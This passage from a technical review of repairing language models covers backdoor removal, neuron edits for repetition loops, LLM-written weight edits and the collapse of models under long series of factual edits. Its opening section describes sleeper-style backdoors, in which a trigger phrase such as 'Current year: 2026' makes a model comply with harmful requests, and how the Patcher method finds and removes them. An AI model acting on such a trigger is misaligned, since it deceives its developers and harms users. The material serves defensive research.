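The paracetamol error has a clear subject and one right answer. The fault is less well defined when a model helps someone plan a crime. The developer wants the model to refuse similar requests in any wording but still answer harmless questions on the same subject, and one flagged output doesn't show where the boundary between the two lies.

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) argues that fact editors are too narrow for such failures. Its method starts from one reported unsafe response and assumes that a backdoor may have caused it. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in the training data, that makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In one example, the trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2026" at the start of a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

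Patcher first measures how strongly each word of the reported prompt affects the probability of the unsafe response. It splits the words into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. It then inserts the trigger into other harmful requests and fine-tunes the model to refuse those requests both with and without it. KL penalties keep the model's behaviour steady on harmless prompts and on harmful requests without the trigger.

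Gao and colleagues report that this removed several types of backdoor while preserving the model's usefulness. But besides the single flag, the repair needs clean sets of harmful and harmless prompts, which the developer must supply. The grouping step also always produces a high-scoring group, whether or not a trigger exists. Gao and colleagues report that the method stays reliable when the cause is uncertain, which matters because a user who reports a bad answer can't tell whether a backdoor caused it.

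Some behavioural faults respond to very small edits. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in loops when they write long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. A setting that penalises repeated words can suppress such loops, but a strong penalty made another Gemma model invent commands in computer code to avoid repeating the correct ones.

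In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by their influence on the repeated word and tested changes to the top candidates. In the smallest model, reversing the output of a single neuron stopped every loop on the prompts used to choose it. The largest model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced loops across four models from 46 in 384 answers to 12, with no detectable loss on general tests.

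That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that one neuron causes repetition. For one of the four models, and for the smallest model in its reasoning mode, random edits of the same size did about as well. The rankings also changed from one looping answer to the next. In the smallest model, the strongest signal for the repeated word appeared in layers 13 to 15, but the best edits were in layers 10 and 12. Lazaridis and colleagues note that research on factual editing had found the same mismatch between where a fact shows up and where an edit works best. In the two larger models, when there was room for longer answers, the remaining failures shifted towards endless self-correction over facts the models couldn't recall, such as a list of television episodes, and changing a few neurons can't supply those facts.

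General tests may also be the wrong place to look for damage. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given real help with a harmful request, and built a test of the prompts around each one. The test adds 29 neighbouring prompts:

- 19 are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which a repaired model should refuse.
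- 5 are harmless requests with the same structure.
- 5 are harmless requests that reuse the dangerous words.

If the original request was how to silence a pistol with household materials, a harmless neighbouring prompt might be a question about quietening a noisy room with the same materials, or about the law on silencers. One score is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and another is the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

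Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods and found severe losses on harmless neighbours even where scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, hardly changed. A stable exam score is therefore weak evidence that a repair was precise. These methods alter a model's activations, the temporary signals it produces while answering, and leave its weights unchanged, so the result doesn't measure the side effects of weight edits. A developer could run the same test on a model with edited weights.

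### Language models that write the changes

ROME and fine-tuning apply a fixed procedure to every error. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tried having a general-purpose language model edit the weights instead. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at maths. Astra could inspect the weights with code and run the small model on a limited number of practice batches, but could not train it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Fan and colleagues later had a 27-billion-parameter model do the same kind of editing on itself.

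Before the edit, 93% of the small model's answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens, mostly because it kept repeating its doubts. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the outputs of two layers. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out the exact change that it made to 64 columns of weights in each layer:

*W*′ = *W* − 6*uu*ᵀ*W*

*u* is the direction, and *uu*ᵀ*W* is the part of the output that lies along it. Subtracting that part once would remove it, but the edit subtracts it six times, which reverses it and leaves it at five times its original strength. After the edit, about a third of answers still hit the limit.

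Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objected that the small model had a looping fault, not a weakness in maths. Syed's measurements support this, since the unedited model solved 41.0% of the problems with its reasoning mode switched off. The benefit of Astra's edit also depends heavily on the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the edit raised the score only from about 15% to 19%.

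Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and got an even larger gain, from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude used a different repair, which made the model's choice of final words more random and adjusted the probabilities of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. When Kundu had Claude edit a small Gemma model that rarely looped, no edit helped. The ability to write a successful repair is therefore reproducible, but so far the large gains have come from removing a problem that kept the model from using skills it already had.

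Ordinary training can also remove this obstacle. Syed fine-tuned only the weights with the most influence on the model's own correct answers. Changing 140 weights was enough to reach 39.0% with the 4,096-token limit, and 50 training examples were enough for an edit of 1,398 weights. Fine-tuning 1,398 randomly chosen weights barely helped, but fine-tuning 139,750 random weights, close to the size of Astra's edit, reached 43.4%. An edit to a tiny share of a model's weights can therefore be large enough to stop the loops without locating their cause.

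Syed also found that one of these trained edits worked much like adding the same three fixed signals to every step of the model's reasoning. Adding those signals to the unedited model gave about the same accuracy as the edit. This resembles the activation methods in PatchBench, so there is reason to test weight edits on neighbouring prompts as well. The edits carried over to another set of maths problems. On a coding test with reasoning switched off, the score fell from 34.1% to 29.3% after the largest edit, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

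A broader test suggests the Qwen repair was a favourable case. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave five language models 42 tasks, including 13 repairs. Their score multiplies the improvement by a penalty for collateral damage, so a 10% drop on unrelated tests lowers the score by 20%. It also deducts up to 10% each for the size of the edit and the computation used. Average scores on repairs ranged from 0.187 to 0.571 out of 1, and the highest came from a model that skipped the four looping tasks. Marasini and colleagues conclude that the models largely failed to fix targeted behaviour without harming general abilities.

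These averages combine failed repairs with harmful ones, so they don't show how often each occurred. The benchmark also gives zero to any run that its monitoring flags for a possible rule violation. Nobody had yet reviewed those runs, so the true scores may be higher. The strongest models did much better at writing small networks from scratch. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829 on that task and 0.404 on repairs. Changing part of a trained language model is harder because the editor has to preserve everything it didn't write.

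Small networks with an exact specification are easier to repair. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan should go to automated planning or to a physicist, then planted faults in 18 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 received the clinical rules and each network's weights, but had no data and could not run the networks. The model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 and repaired all 16, changing a median of three numbers.

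These networks were small, with 433 to 4,801 parameters. A repair counted as successful if the network was wrong on no more than 5% of the requests affected by the fault, so a few dangerous errors could remain. Claude also missed two of the three hidden triggers and, when not pressed for an answer, cleared only two of five healthy networks. In a repair loop, that kind of false alarm could lead a developer to try to repair a working network. Fine-tuning also repaired every faulty network, although it changed nearly every parameter.

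Nusrat and Nusrat also ran each edited network in 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use for speed. This format keeps only about three significant digits, so a repair that relies on a small difference between large numbers can fail. For example, 2,000.4 minus 2,000 is positive, but rounding 2,000.4 to 2,000 makes the difference zero. These networks escalate a request only when their output is positive, so the same rounding could send an impossible plan to automated planning. A developer should therefore test a repair in the number format the deployed model will use.

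A repair is also specific to the weights it was made for. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that calculate edits from a network's weights. Running the program again on a separately trained network produced a new edit that worked, but copying the old edit to that network did not reproduce the gain. A developer who retrains a model from scratch may have to recalculate its repairs.

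Two good repairs can also interfere with each other. In Syed's tests with the 32,768-token limit, the model solved 52.1% of the MATH-500 problems with Astra's edit and 45.6% with Syed's largest edit. A model with both edits at full strength solved 49.7%, because it now stopped reasoning too early. When Syed halved the strength of the second edit, the combined score rose to 62.2%.

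## Why do models break down after many edits in a row?

Each edit slightly disturbs other answers, and these disturbances add up over hundreds or thousands of edits. The edited weights can also grow, which makes later edits larger and more disruptive. A model may therefore decline slowly, then lose its general abilities and most of its earlier repairs within a short run of edits. Researchers have attributed this to overlapping facts, accumulated noise, growing weights and damage to a layer's strongest responses. These explanations largely describe different stages of one process. Nearly all the evidence comes from ROME, MEMIT and related editing methods on open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

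### Slow decline, then sudden failure

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied four series of edits, each with 1,000 edits, all to different subjects, to the open models GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which the original model gives a low probability, such as a wrong city for a university's headquarters.

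With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but facts about related subjects kept changing and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Then, between about the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit wiped out almost all the previous ones. The model could no longer do simple language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and further edits stopped working. Gupta and colleagues called this a "disabling edit". On average, disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

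Fine-tuning on one fact at a time lost earlier edits much faster than ROME did, but without the sudden failure. This suggested that the slow decline and the sudden failure had different causes.

### When a single edit is enough

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that ROME could destroy a model with a single edit. They used it to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. When they asked the edited model for a story, it produced a string of brackets. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

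*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* found that single edits rarely caused a model to collapse. It measured collapse by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Before editing, the three models scored between 37 and 68. Across the CounterFact dataset, 77 edits collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B, which is less than 0.4% of the edits in each model. But a long series of edits is likely to include one that causes a collapse. At GPT-J's rate, a random series would reach its first such edit after about 260 edits on average, which fits the range that Gupta and colleagues observed.

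The same team found the cause in a second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). ROME's update formula divides the correction by *k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ, where *k*ₑ is the key of the edited fact. The published code mixed two versions of that key. One was an average over several random opening phrases, which helps the edit hold in different contexts, and the other came from the bare prompt. The two are usually similar, but when the subject is the first word of the prompt, the bare key is very different because the model has no earlier words to combine with it. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the collapse cases and 12.78 in normal ones.

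A small example shows why this is so destructive. Suppose the averaged key is (1, 0), the bare key is (0.004, 1) and *C* is the identity matrix. The denominator is then 0.004, so ROME multiplies its change to the weights by 250. The bare prompt still gets the right output, because its overlap with the averaged key is 0.004, and 0.004 × 250 = 1. But an ordinary prompt with a key of (1, 0) receives 250 times the intended correction.

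Yang and colleagues also explain why Llama 2 collapsed less often. Its software puts a special marker before every prompt, so the subject never comes first. When the team removed the marker, Llama models collapsed in these cases too. In the 21 cases where Llama 2 collapsed with the marker in place, the subject ended in a full stop, and the team did not explain why this pattern occurred.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse. Among GPT-J's collapse cases, the highest perplexity after an edit fell from 25,909 to 52. With this change, all of those edits worked when a random opening phrase came before the prompt, but only 31% worked on the bare prompt, so some errors remained for users who typed the plain question.

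In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) independently found the same mistake and tested the corrected program on 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J. The model did not collapse suddenly. At the end, it still preferred the new answer for 98% of the edited facts, compared with 62% under the original program. But it kept the right answer for only 60% of related facts, compared with 81% when each edit started from a fresh model. The edits also kept getting larger as the series went on. The programming mistake therefore explains why one edit could destroy a model, but not why a long series of normal edits slowly destroys it.

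### Facts that share a direction

In the worked example with two drugs, the ibuprofen key overlapped with the paracetamol key by 0.6, so correcting one dose changed the other. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended this calculation to any number of ROME edits. After *n* edits, the layer's output for an unedited fact *j* has moved by

*p*₁ⱼ*δ*₁ + *p*₂ⱼ*δ*₂ + … + *p*ₙⱼ*δ*ₙ

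Here *δ*ᵢ is the correction that edit *i* makes to its own fact, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of it that reaches fact *j*, calculated as in the drug example. If the developer has already edited fact *j*, only later edits disturb it, so the oldest edits accumulate the most interference.

The interference would disappear if every *p*ᵢⱼ were zero. That requires the keys to be at right angles to one another, after an adjustment for how common each direction is in ordinary text. But a layer with three inputs has room for only three such directions, so if it represents six facts, some of their keys must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

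Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps between 128 subjects from CounterFact in models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They found overlaps in every layer of every model, most of them close to zero but a few very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", both native speakers of Russian, had an overlap of 1.00. An edit to that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlapped just as much, although different companies make them. Larger models had less overlap than smaller ones from the same family, which suggests they should tolerate more edits.

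Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason for failure and argue that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. Their own measurements make that rate less certain. The overlaps average about zero, so some edits push a fact one way and others push it back. If the pushes were independent, a hundred times as many edits would cause only about ten times as much drift. Drift grows in proportion to the number of edits only if the edits push in the same direction.

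### When the disturbances agree

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai et al., 2025) studies that agreement by splitting each edit into two vectors. The activation vector, *b*, determines which inputs trigger the edit, and the influence vector, *a*, determines what the edit adds to the output. For an input with key *k*, edit *i* adds (*b*ᵢᵀ*k*)*a*ᵢ.

They then defined "superimposed noise" as the extra change that other edits cause to an edited fact. If *Δ*ᵢ is the change that edit *i* makes to the weights, the noise for fact *e* is

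‖*Δ*₁*k*ₑ + *Δ*₂*k*ₑ + … + *Δ*ₙ*k*ₑ‖² − ‖*Δ*ₑ*k*ₑ‖²

The first term is the squared size of the combined change from all the edits, and the second is the squared size of the change from the fact's own edit. The noise depends on how strongly the wrong edits respond to the fact and how closely their influence vectors align.

Suppose the fact's own edit moves its output by 1 unit, and each of 1,000 other edits moves it by 0.01. If the changes are all at right angles to one another, the noise is 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1. If they all point the same way, the total change is 11 units and the noise is 11² − 1 = 120. The overlap between the facts is equally weak in both cases, but the noise in the second case would ruin the repair.

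Cao and colleagues tracked this noise in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. Edits succeeded less often as it rose, and success dropped sharply past a certain level. They also compared MEMIT with AlphaEdit, which is designed to avoid disturbing old facts. AlphaEdit's edits responded much less to the wrong inputs, but its performance still declined substantially over a long series of edits, so reducing the overlap between keys was not enough to prevent the decline.

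Noise and failure both increase with the number of edits, so a correlation between them doesn't prove that noise causes failure. The later version of the work provides better evidence because it tests what happens when the noise is reduced. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping influence vectors apart reduced the noise and improved editing performance by 16.8% over the strongest competing method.

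Influence vectors may line up because later edits reuse the same few weights. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) observed this reuse in models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed a varied set of weights, but later ones kept changing the same small group, mostly in the same direction. The earlier edits stored in those weights gradually disappeared.

### How fast the weights can grow

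Small changes that keep adding up also make the weights larger. Liu and colleagues, whose work on batch and sequential editing appeared earlier, proved how fast this can happen. They measured the size of an edited matrix by its Frobenius norm: square every weight, add the squares and take the square root. If *W*₀ is the original matrix and *W*ₜ is the matrix after *t* edits, the upper limits are:

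- **Past edits ignored**, as in plain MEMIT: ‖*W*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*W*₀‖ + *C*ᵣ*t* / (2√*λ*)
- **Past edits included as a constraint**, as in AlphaEdit: ‖*W*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*W*₀‖ + (*C*ᵣ*C*ₖ/*α*)(1 + log *t*)
- **Result equal to batch editing**: ‖*W*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*W*₀‖ + *C*ᵣ*C*ₖ/*α*

*C*ᵣ is the largest correction to the layer's output that any edit requires, and *C*ₖ is the size of the largest key. *λ* is the smallest eigenvalue of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which measures how strongly the old facts constrain the weights along the input direction they constrain least. *α* is the minimum coverage that the keys provide, on average, in any input direction.

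The theorem assumes that *C*ᵣ and *C*ₖ stay fixed throughout the series, and that *α* is above zero. Without a positive *α*, some direction could have almost no protection, and an edit there could be enormous.

Liu and colleagues show where the three rates come from with a layer that has just one weight. The old knowledge counts as one fact, every key equals 1, and every edit requires the same correction, *r*:

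- An editor that ignores the past balances each new fact against the old knowledge alone. Every edit therefore adds *r*/2, and the thousandth is as large as the first.
- When past edits act as a constraint, each new fact has to compete with all the earlier ones. The first edit adds *r*/2, the second *r*/3 and the third *r*/4. The total keeps growing, but only as fast as a logarithm.
- Batch editing balances all the facts in one calculation. The total change is *t* corrections divided by *t* + 1, which never exceeds *r*.

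The table shows the total change to the weight, in multiples of *r*.

| Edits | Past edits ignored | Past edits as a constraint | Equal to batch editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

A sequential editor can match batch editing if it subtracts what earlier edits contributed before it adds the next one. An editor that uses earlier edits only as a constraint makes each new edit smaller but never removes the accumulated change.

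This example is the worst case. If an editor repeated the same correction and measured the remaining error each time, it would have less to correct with each repeat. But in a real series, each edit usually concerns a different fact and brings a new error with it.

Liu and colleagues also considered editors that trim each change after calculating it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. Trimming doesn't alter the type of growth, and in their tests on Llama 3 8B it delayed collapse by a few hundred edits at most.

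Their measurements rank the editors in the same order as the theorem. They made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to four models with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. With editors that did not account for past edits, the weights grew quickly and the models lost much of their language ability within a few hundred edits. Constrained editors lasted for thousands of edits. But with the constrained version of MEMIT, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, and editing success and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply at the same point.

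Even the constant limit allows some growth. In Qwen3-8B, under the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, the norm of the fastest-growing layer rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000 and was still rising.

The measurements are also more persuasive than the proof for series of this length. The proof of the second and third limits requires the edited keys to cover every input direction, but an edited layer in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 input directions, so 10,000 keys can't cover them all. The old facts still provide some protection in the remaining directions, but the proof requires that protection to increase with each edit, and it doesn't.

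### Why the end comes quickly

The second limit is logarithmic, so it rises ever more slowly. Liu and colleagues explain that it still doesn't rule out a sudden explosion at 6,000 edits, because *C*ᵣ and *C*ₖ may stop being constant. A sequential editor normally calculates each key and correction from the model it's editing. The correction, *v* − *Wk*, depends on the current weights, so larger weights can produce a larger correction. Larger changes in an early layer can also produce larger keys in later ones.

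Large edits can then make later edits larger. If every edit increased the norm of the weights by 1%, the norm would be about 21,000 times its original size after 1,000 edits. The theorem therefore describes a model that is still healthy, but it can't guarantee that a model near collapse will stay within limits calculated earlier, because those limits rise as the weights grow. Batch-equivalent editing avoids much of this feedback by calculating its keys and corrections from the original weights.

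*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop, in which the weight norm grows exponentially. The researchers also tracked the edited layer's internal signals on 1,000 factual prompts that weren't part of the edits. As edits accumulated, the signals shifted away from normal and became more scattered, and this drift accelerated sharply between 100 and 500 edits. When the researchers held the size of each new value to a level measured on the original model, the signals stayed close to normal. This supports the feedback explanation, because the intervention broke the loop by keeping large weights from leading to large values.

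### The strongest directions

The norm measures how far the weights have moved, but some changes of the same size do much more harm than others. To find out which, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, separated the weight matrices of Llama 3 8B into simpler parts. Any matrix can be written as a sum:

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *σ*₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

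Each part, or component, responds to one pattern of input and produces one pattern of output. It multiplies the amount of the input that lies along the direction *v*ᵢ by the strength *σ*ᵢ and outputs the result along the direction *u*ᵢ. Mathematicians call *v*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ singular directions and *σ*ᵢ a singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, so the components work independently. The leading directions are those of the components with the largest strengths.

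Zhang and colleagues first rebuilt the matrices from only their strongest components. The components that make up the first 5% of the total strength, or energy, recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four language tasks. Guessing may account for part of that score, since the tasks offer only a few possible answers. The result still suggests that a small number of components support much of the model's general ability.

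The team then added random changes of equal size to different groups of components. Changes to the strongest groups reduced performance sharply, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because there are fewer strong components and each received a larger share of the change.

The main experiment used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability were stable in the early rounds, but both deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had collapsed almost completely by round 20. Over the same period, the leading directions gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their original positions.

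The timing leaves some doubt about cause and effect, because the team's overall measure of the leading components dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. Small rotations may have caused the early losses, since these components are so sensitive. Zhang and colleagues built a filter, REVIVE, that removes the part of each edit that would affect the leading directions. Edited models kept more of their abilities with the filter, which is stronger evidence that damage to these directions contributes to collapse.

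A perpendicular shift in a layer's leading direction also doesn't prove that the original component has gone. Suppose the layer's strongest component has a strength of 10, and repeated edits build up a new one at right angles to it. The leading direction is unchanged when the new component reaches 9, but has turned by 90 degrees when it reaches 11, although the original component is still there. The model can still fail, because later layers rescale the signal before using it, and a very strong new component can make everything else too weak to have much effect.

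### Do the explanations compete?

These explanations mostly fit together. Because of superposition, an edit can affect other facts, and noise builds up when those effects point the same way. As changes accumulate, the weights grow and each new edit can become larger. Eventually the accumulated change displaces the layer's leading directions, and the model loses general abilities as well as individual facts. The slow decline and the sudden collapse can therefore be part of the same process, even without the programming mistake in ROME. But the teams measured different parts in separate experiments, so the full sequence is an inference.

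Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. Liu and colleagues found that batch editing still worked after 10,000 edits, even though it stores the same overlapping facts. This suggests that superposition alone isn't enough to cause collapse. Overlap makes interference possible, but how the editor combines its changes has a large effect on whether the interference builds up.

Two studies also differ on which directions are fragile. Zhang and colleagues found the greatest harm in the strongest directions of the weights and moved edits into the weaker ones. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the model's internal signals instead, and warns about directions in which those signals normally vary very little, because a small edit there is large compared with the usual signal. The two studies measured different things, so both could be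 right, but a direction that is weak in the weights isn't necessarily a safe place for an edit. The second study also found that the signal directions move as edits accumulate, especially the weakest, so a safe region calculated from the original model may not stay safe.

The evidence is less relevant to companies such as Cursor. Their reinforcement learning doesn't calculate keys and values for individual facts, so Liu and colleagues' limits don't apply. But every model has weight norms and singular directions, and a company could track both from one checkpoint to the next.

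Not every editor gets worse as edits accumulate. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that recent methods that survive long series of edits all rescale the training signal for each edit, using running statistics from the series so far. Removing this step caused immediate collapse, whereas with it, early edits could even help later ones succeed. The team proved that this rescaling, combined with a penalty on large changes, keeps the size of the updates within a fixed limit and makes them interfere less and less with one another.

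## Can a model absorb thousands of edits without breaking down?

Recent methods can make 10,000 or more factual edits to a model of about 8 billion parameters without the sudden collapse that ended earlier series of edits. Some restrict where an edit can change the weights, some rescale each edit, and one calculates every new version from the original weights. But a model can be damaged without collapsing. Many corrections fail when a user rewords the question, and the usual tests for side effects are hard to interpret. These long series also consist of edits to isolated facts, so they provide little evidence about repairs to behaviour.

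### Steering edits away from stored facts

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the part of each edit that would disturb stored facts. It examines the keys that ordinary text produces in a layer and finds the input directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix, *P*, keeps the part of a key that lies in these directions and discards the rest. Leaving out a small term that stabilises the calculation, the edit for one fact with key *k* and value *v* is:

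*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*Pk*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*Pk*)

For a protected key, *Pk* is zero, so the output for that key stays the same. In the earlier two-drug example, protecting the ibuprofen key (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48) of the paracetamol key. The edit then changes the top row of weights from (6, −3) to (4, −1.5). Paracetamol drops to 4 grams and ibuprofen stays at 1.2 grams, whereas the plain ROME edit reduced ibuprofen to zero.

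This protection requires a larger change to the weights. In this example, AlphaEdit's change has a length of 2.5, compared with 2 for ROME, because it can use only part of the key to make the correction. If the two keys overlapped by 0.99 instead of 0.6, the length would be about 14. The stabilising term prevents changes that large, but leaves the correction incomplete.

AlphaEdit also protects its earlier edits. After each edit it adds *kk*ᵀ to a running matrix, and later edits incur a penalty for disturbing the directions recorded there. The matrix stays the same size however many edits it covers. HSE, another editor, also considers the edit history when choosing each correction. Liu and colleagues found that after 6,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, HSE's success rate was 97.8% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, but only 64.6% on CounterFact.

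The number of edits a model can take with AlphaEdit varies just as widely. When Liu and colleagues made one CounterFact edit at a time to Llama 3 8B, it failed within about 2,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues made 100 at a time, and the model's general abilities lasted until about 8,000. Ma and colleagues also made edits in groups of 100. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit's success rate was 86.1% on Llama 3 but zero on Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. A developer therefore can't take a safe number of edits from one published test and apply it to another model.

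### Trimming the change afterwards

Another approach lets any editor calculate its change and then trims the result. PRUNE, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, proposed, adds up the changes from all the edits and splits the total into components, each with its own strength. If a component's strength, *σ*, exceeds that of the strongest component in the original weights, *σ*ₘ, PRUNE reduces it to:

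*σ*ₘ + log(*σ*/*σ*ₘ)

The developer chooses the base of the logarithm. With base 2 and an original maximum of 20, a component of strength 160 shrinks to 23.

PRUNE is based on the idea that very strong components of the total change mostly contain repetition. If a developer made the same edit 100 times, the total change would be 100 times as strong but contain no new information. In Llama 2 7B, the strongest component of MEMIT's total change grew from 23 after 100 edits to 935 after 200. After 100 ZsRE edits with MEMIT alone, the model's scores on reasoning, summarisation and other tasks had fallen to nearly zero. With PRUNE added, they stayed close to the unedited model's scores.

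But trimming only delays the collapse, as Liu and colleagues' growth limits predict. When Zhang and colleagues used PRUNE to make 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, the method ended with a success rate of zero.

REVIVE, the filter that Zhang and colleagues built to protect a layer's leading directions, trims edits more selectively. It represents each change to a weight matrix as a table, with a column for each of the matrix's original input directions and a row for each of its original output directions. It then sets the rows and columns of the strongest components to zero and applies what remains. The developer decides what share of the matrix's total strength to protect. Unlike AlphaEdit, REVIVE takes its protected directions from the weights, so it needs no sample of text.

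Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE, which protects a model during editing, over 10,000 edits in groups of 100. It raised MEMIT's success rate with Llama 3 on the ZsRE benchmark from 0.08% to 83.5%. Averaged across the editors tested, the protected models kept about 86% of their original performance on general language tasks. In one layer of GPT-J, the norm of the weights grew from 106 to 20,947 with MEMIT alone, and to 163 with REVIVE added.

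In another test, with 20,000 CounterFact edits, REVIVE raised the success rate by an average of 75%. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because most of the unprotected editors had already collapsed.

The side effects were still considerable. On CounterFact's test of neighbouring facts, the unedited Llama 3 scored 89.7%, but after 10,000 edits the REVIVE versions scored between 55% and 66%. Adding REVIVE to an editor called NSE lowered this score from 86% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NSE's high score came from edits that had failed to change the model. But NSE alone had 78% success on these edits, compared with 7% for the unedited model, so failed edits can explain only part of the drop, and stronger edits probably disturbed more neighbouring facts.

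### When early edits help later ones

Lifelong normalization rescales each edit using statistics from previous edits. In an analysis presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Ma and colleagues describe two signals that the editor records at the chosen layer. One is the layer's input, and the other is a gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change to make the corrected answer more likely. For every entry in these signals, the editor keeps a running mean, *m*, and a running standard deviation, *s*, and replaces each new value *z* with (*z* − *m*)/*s*. If an entry has averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a new value of 3.5 becomes 1. The editor then calculates the weight change, with a penalty for large changes.

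The running mean captures what the edits have in common. Small disturbances do the most damage when they all point the same way, and subtracting the mean removes much of that shared component. The estimate of the mean also improves with every edit. Ma and colleagues tested this by applying the same edits to a fresh model and to one that had already been through a long series of edits. The edits worked better on the previously edited model.

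StableEdit, the team's own editor, adds a short warm-up on practice edits so that these estimates are reliable from the start. After 500,000 edits, Llama 3 gave the corrected answer 72.4% of the time, and 66.9% of the time when the question was reworded. Each edit took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

StableEdit's test on Mistral 7B shows that normalization makes the edits strong enough to work, but it doesn't show that normalization protects the model. Without normalization, StableEdit's success dropped from 78.9% to 39.13%, which Ma and colleagues describe as a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model had scored 39.14%, and the two models' other scores were almost identical too, so the edits had become too small to do anything. The edits' directions are better evidence of protection, because consecutive changes to GPT-J were nearly at right angles to one another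 with normalization but not without it.

The theory also assumes that all the edits come from one unchanging mix of requests. In a repair loop, users might complain about medical doses one month and coding errors the next. When the team warmed up on medical facts before editing general ones, the scores changed by only 0.43 points on average. That is reassuring, but a change of topic midway through a long series of edits would be a harder test.

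### The batch answer, one edit at a time

Liu and colleagues take a different approach in their November 2026 work on batch-equivalent editing. Their method always calculates the new weights from the original ones, *W*₀, and doesn't need to store a list of past edits. It keeps two running sums:

*A* = *λ*₁(*k*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *k*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *λ*₂*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ

*B* = *λ*₁(*r*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *r*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *r*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)

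*K*₀ holds the keys of old knowledge, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the relative importance of the new edits and the old knowledge. Each *r* is the correction that a fact needs in the original model, *v* − *W*₀*k*. The new weights are:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*⁻¹

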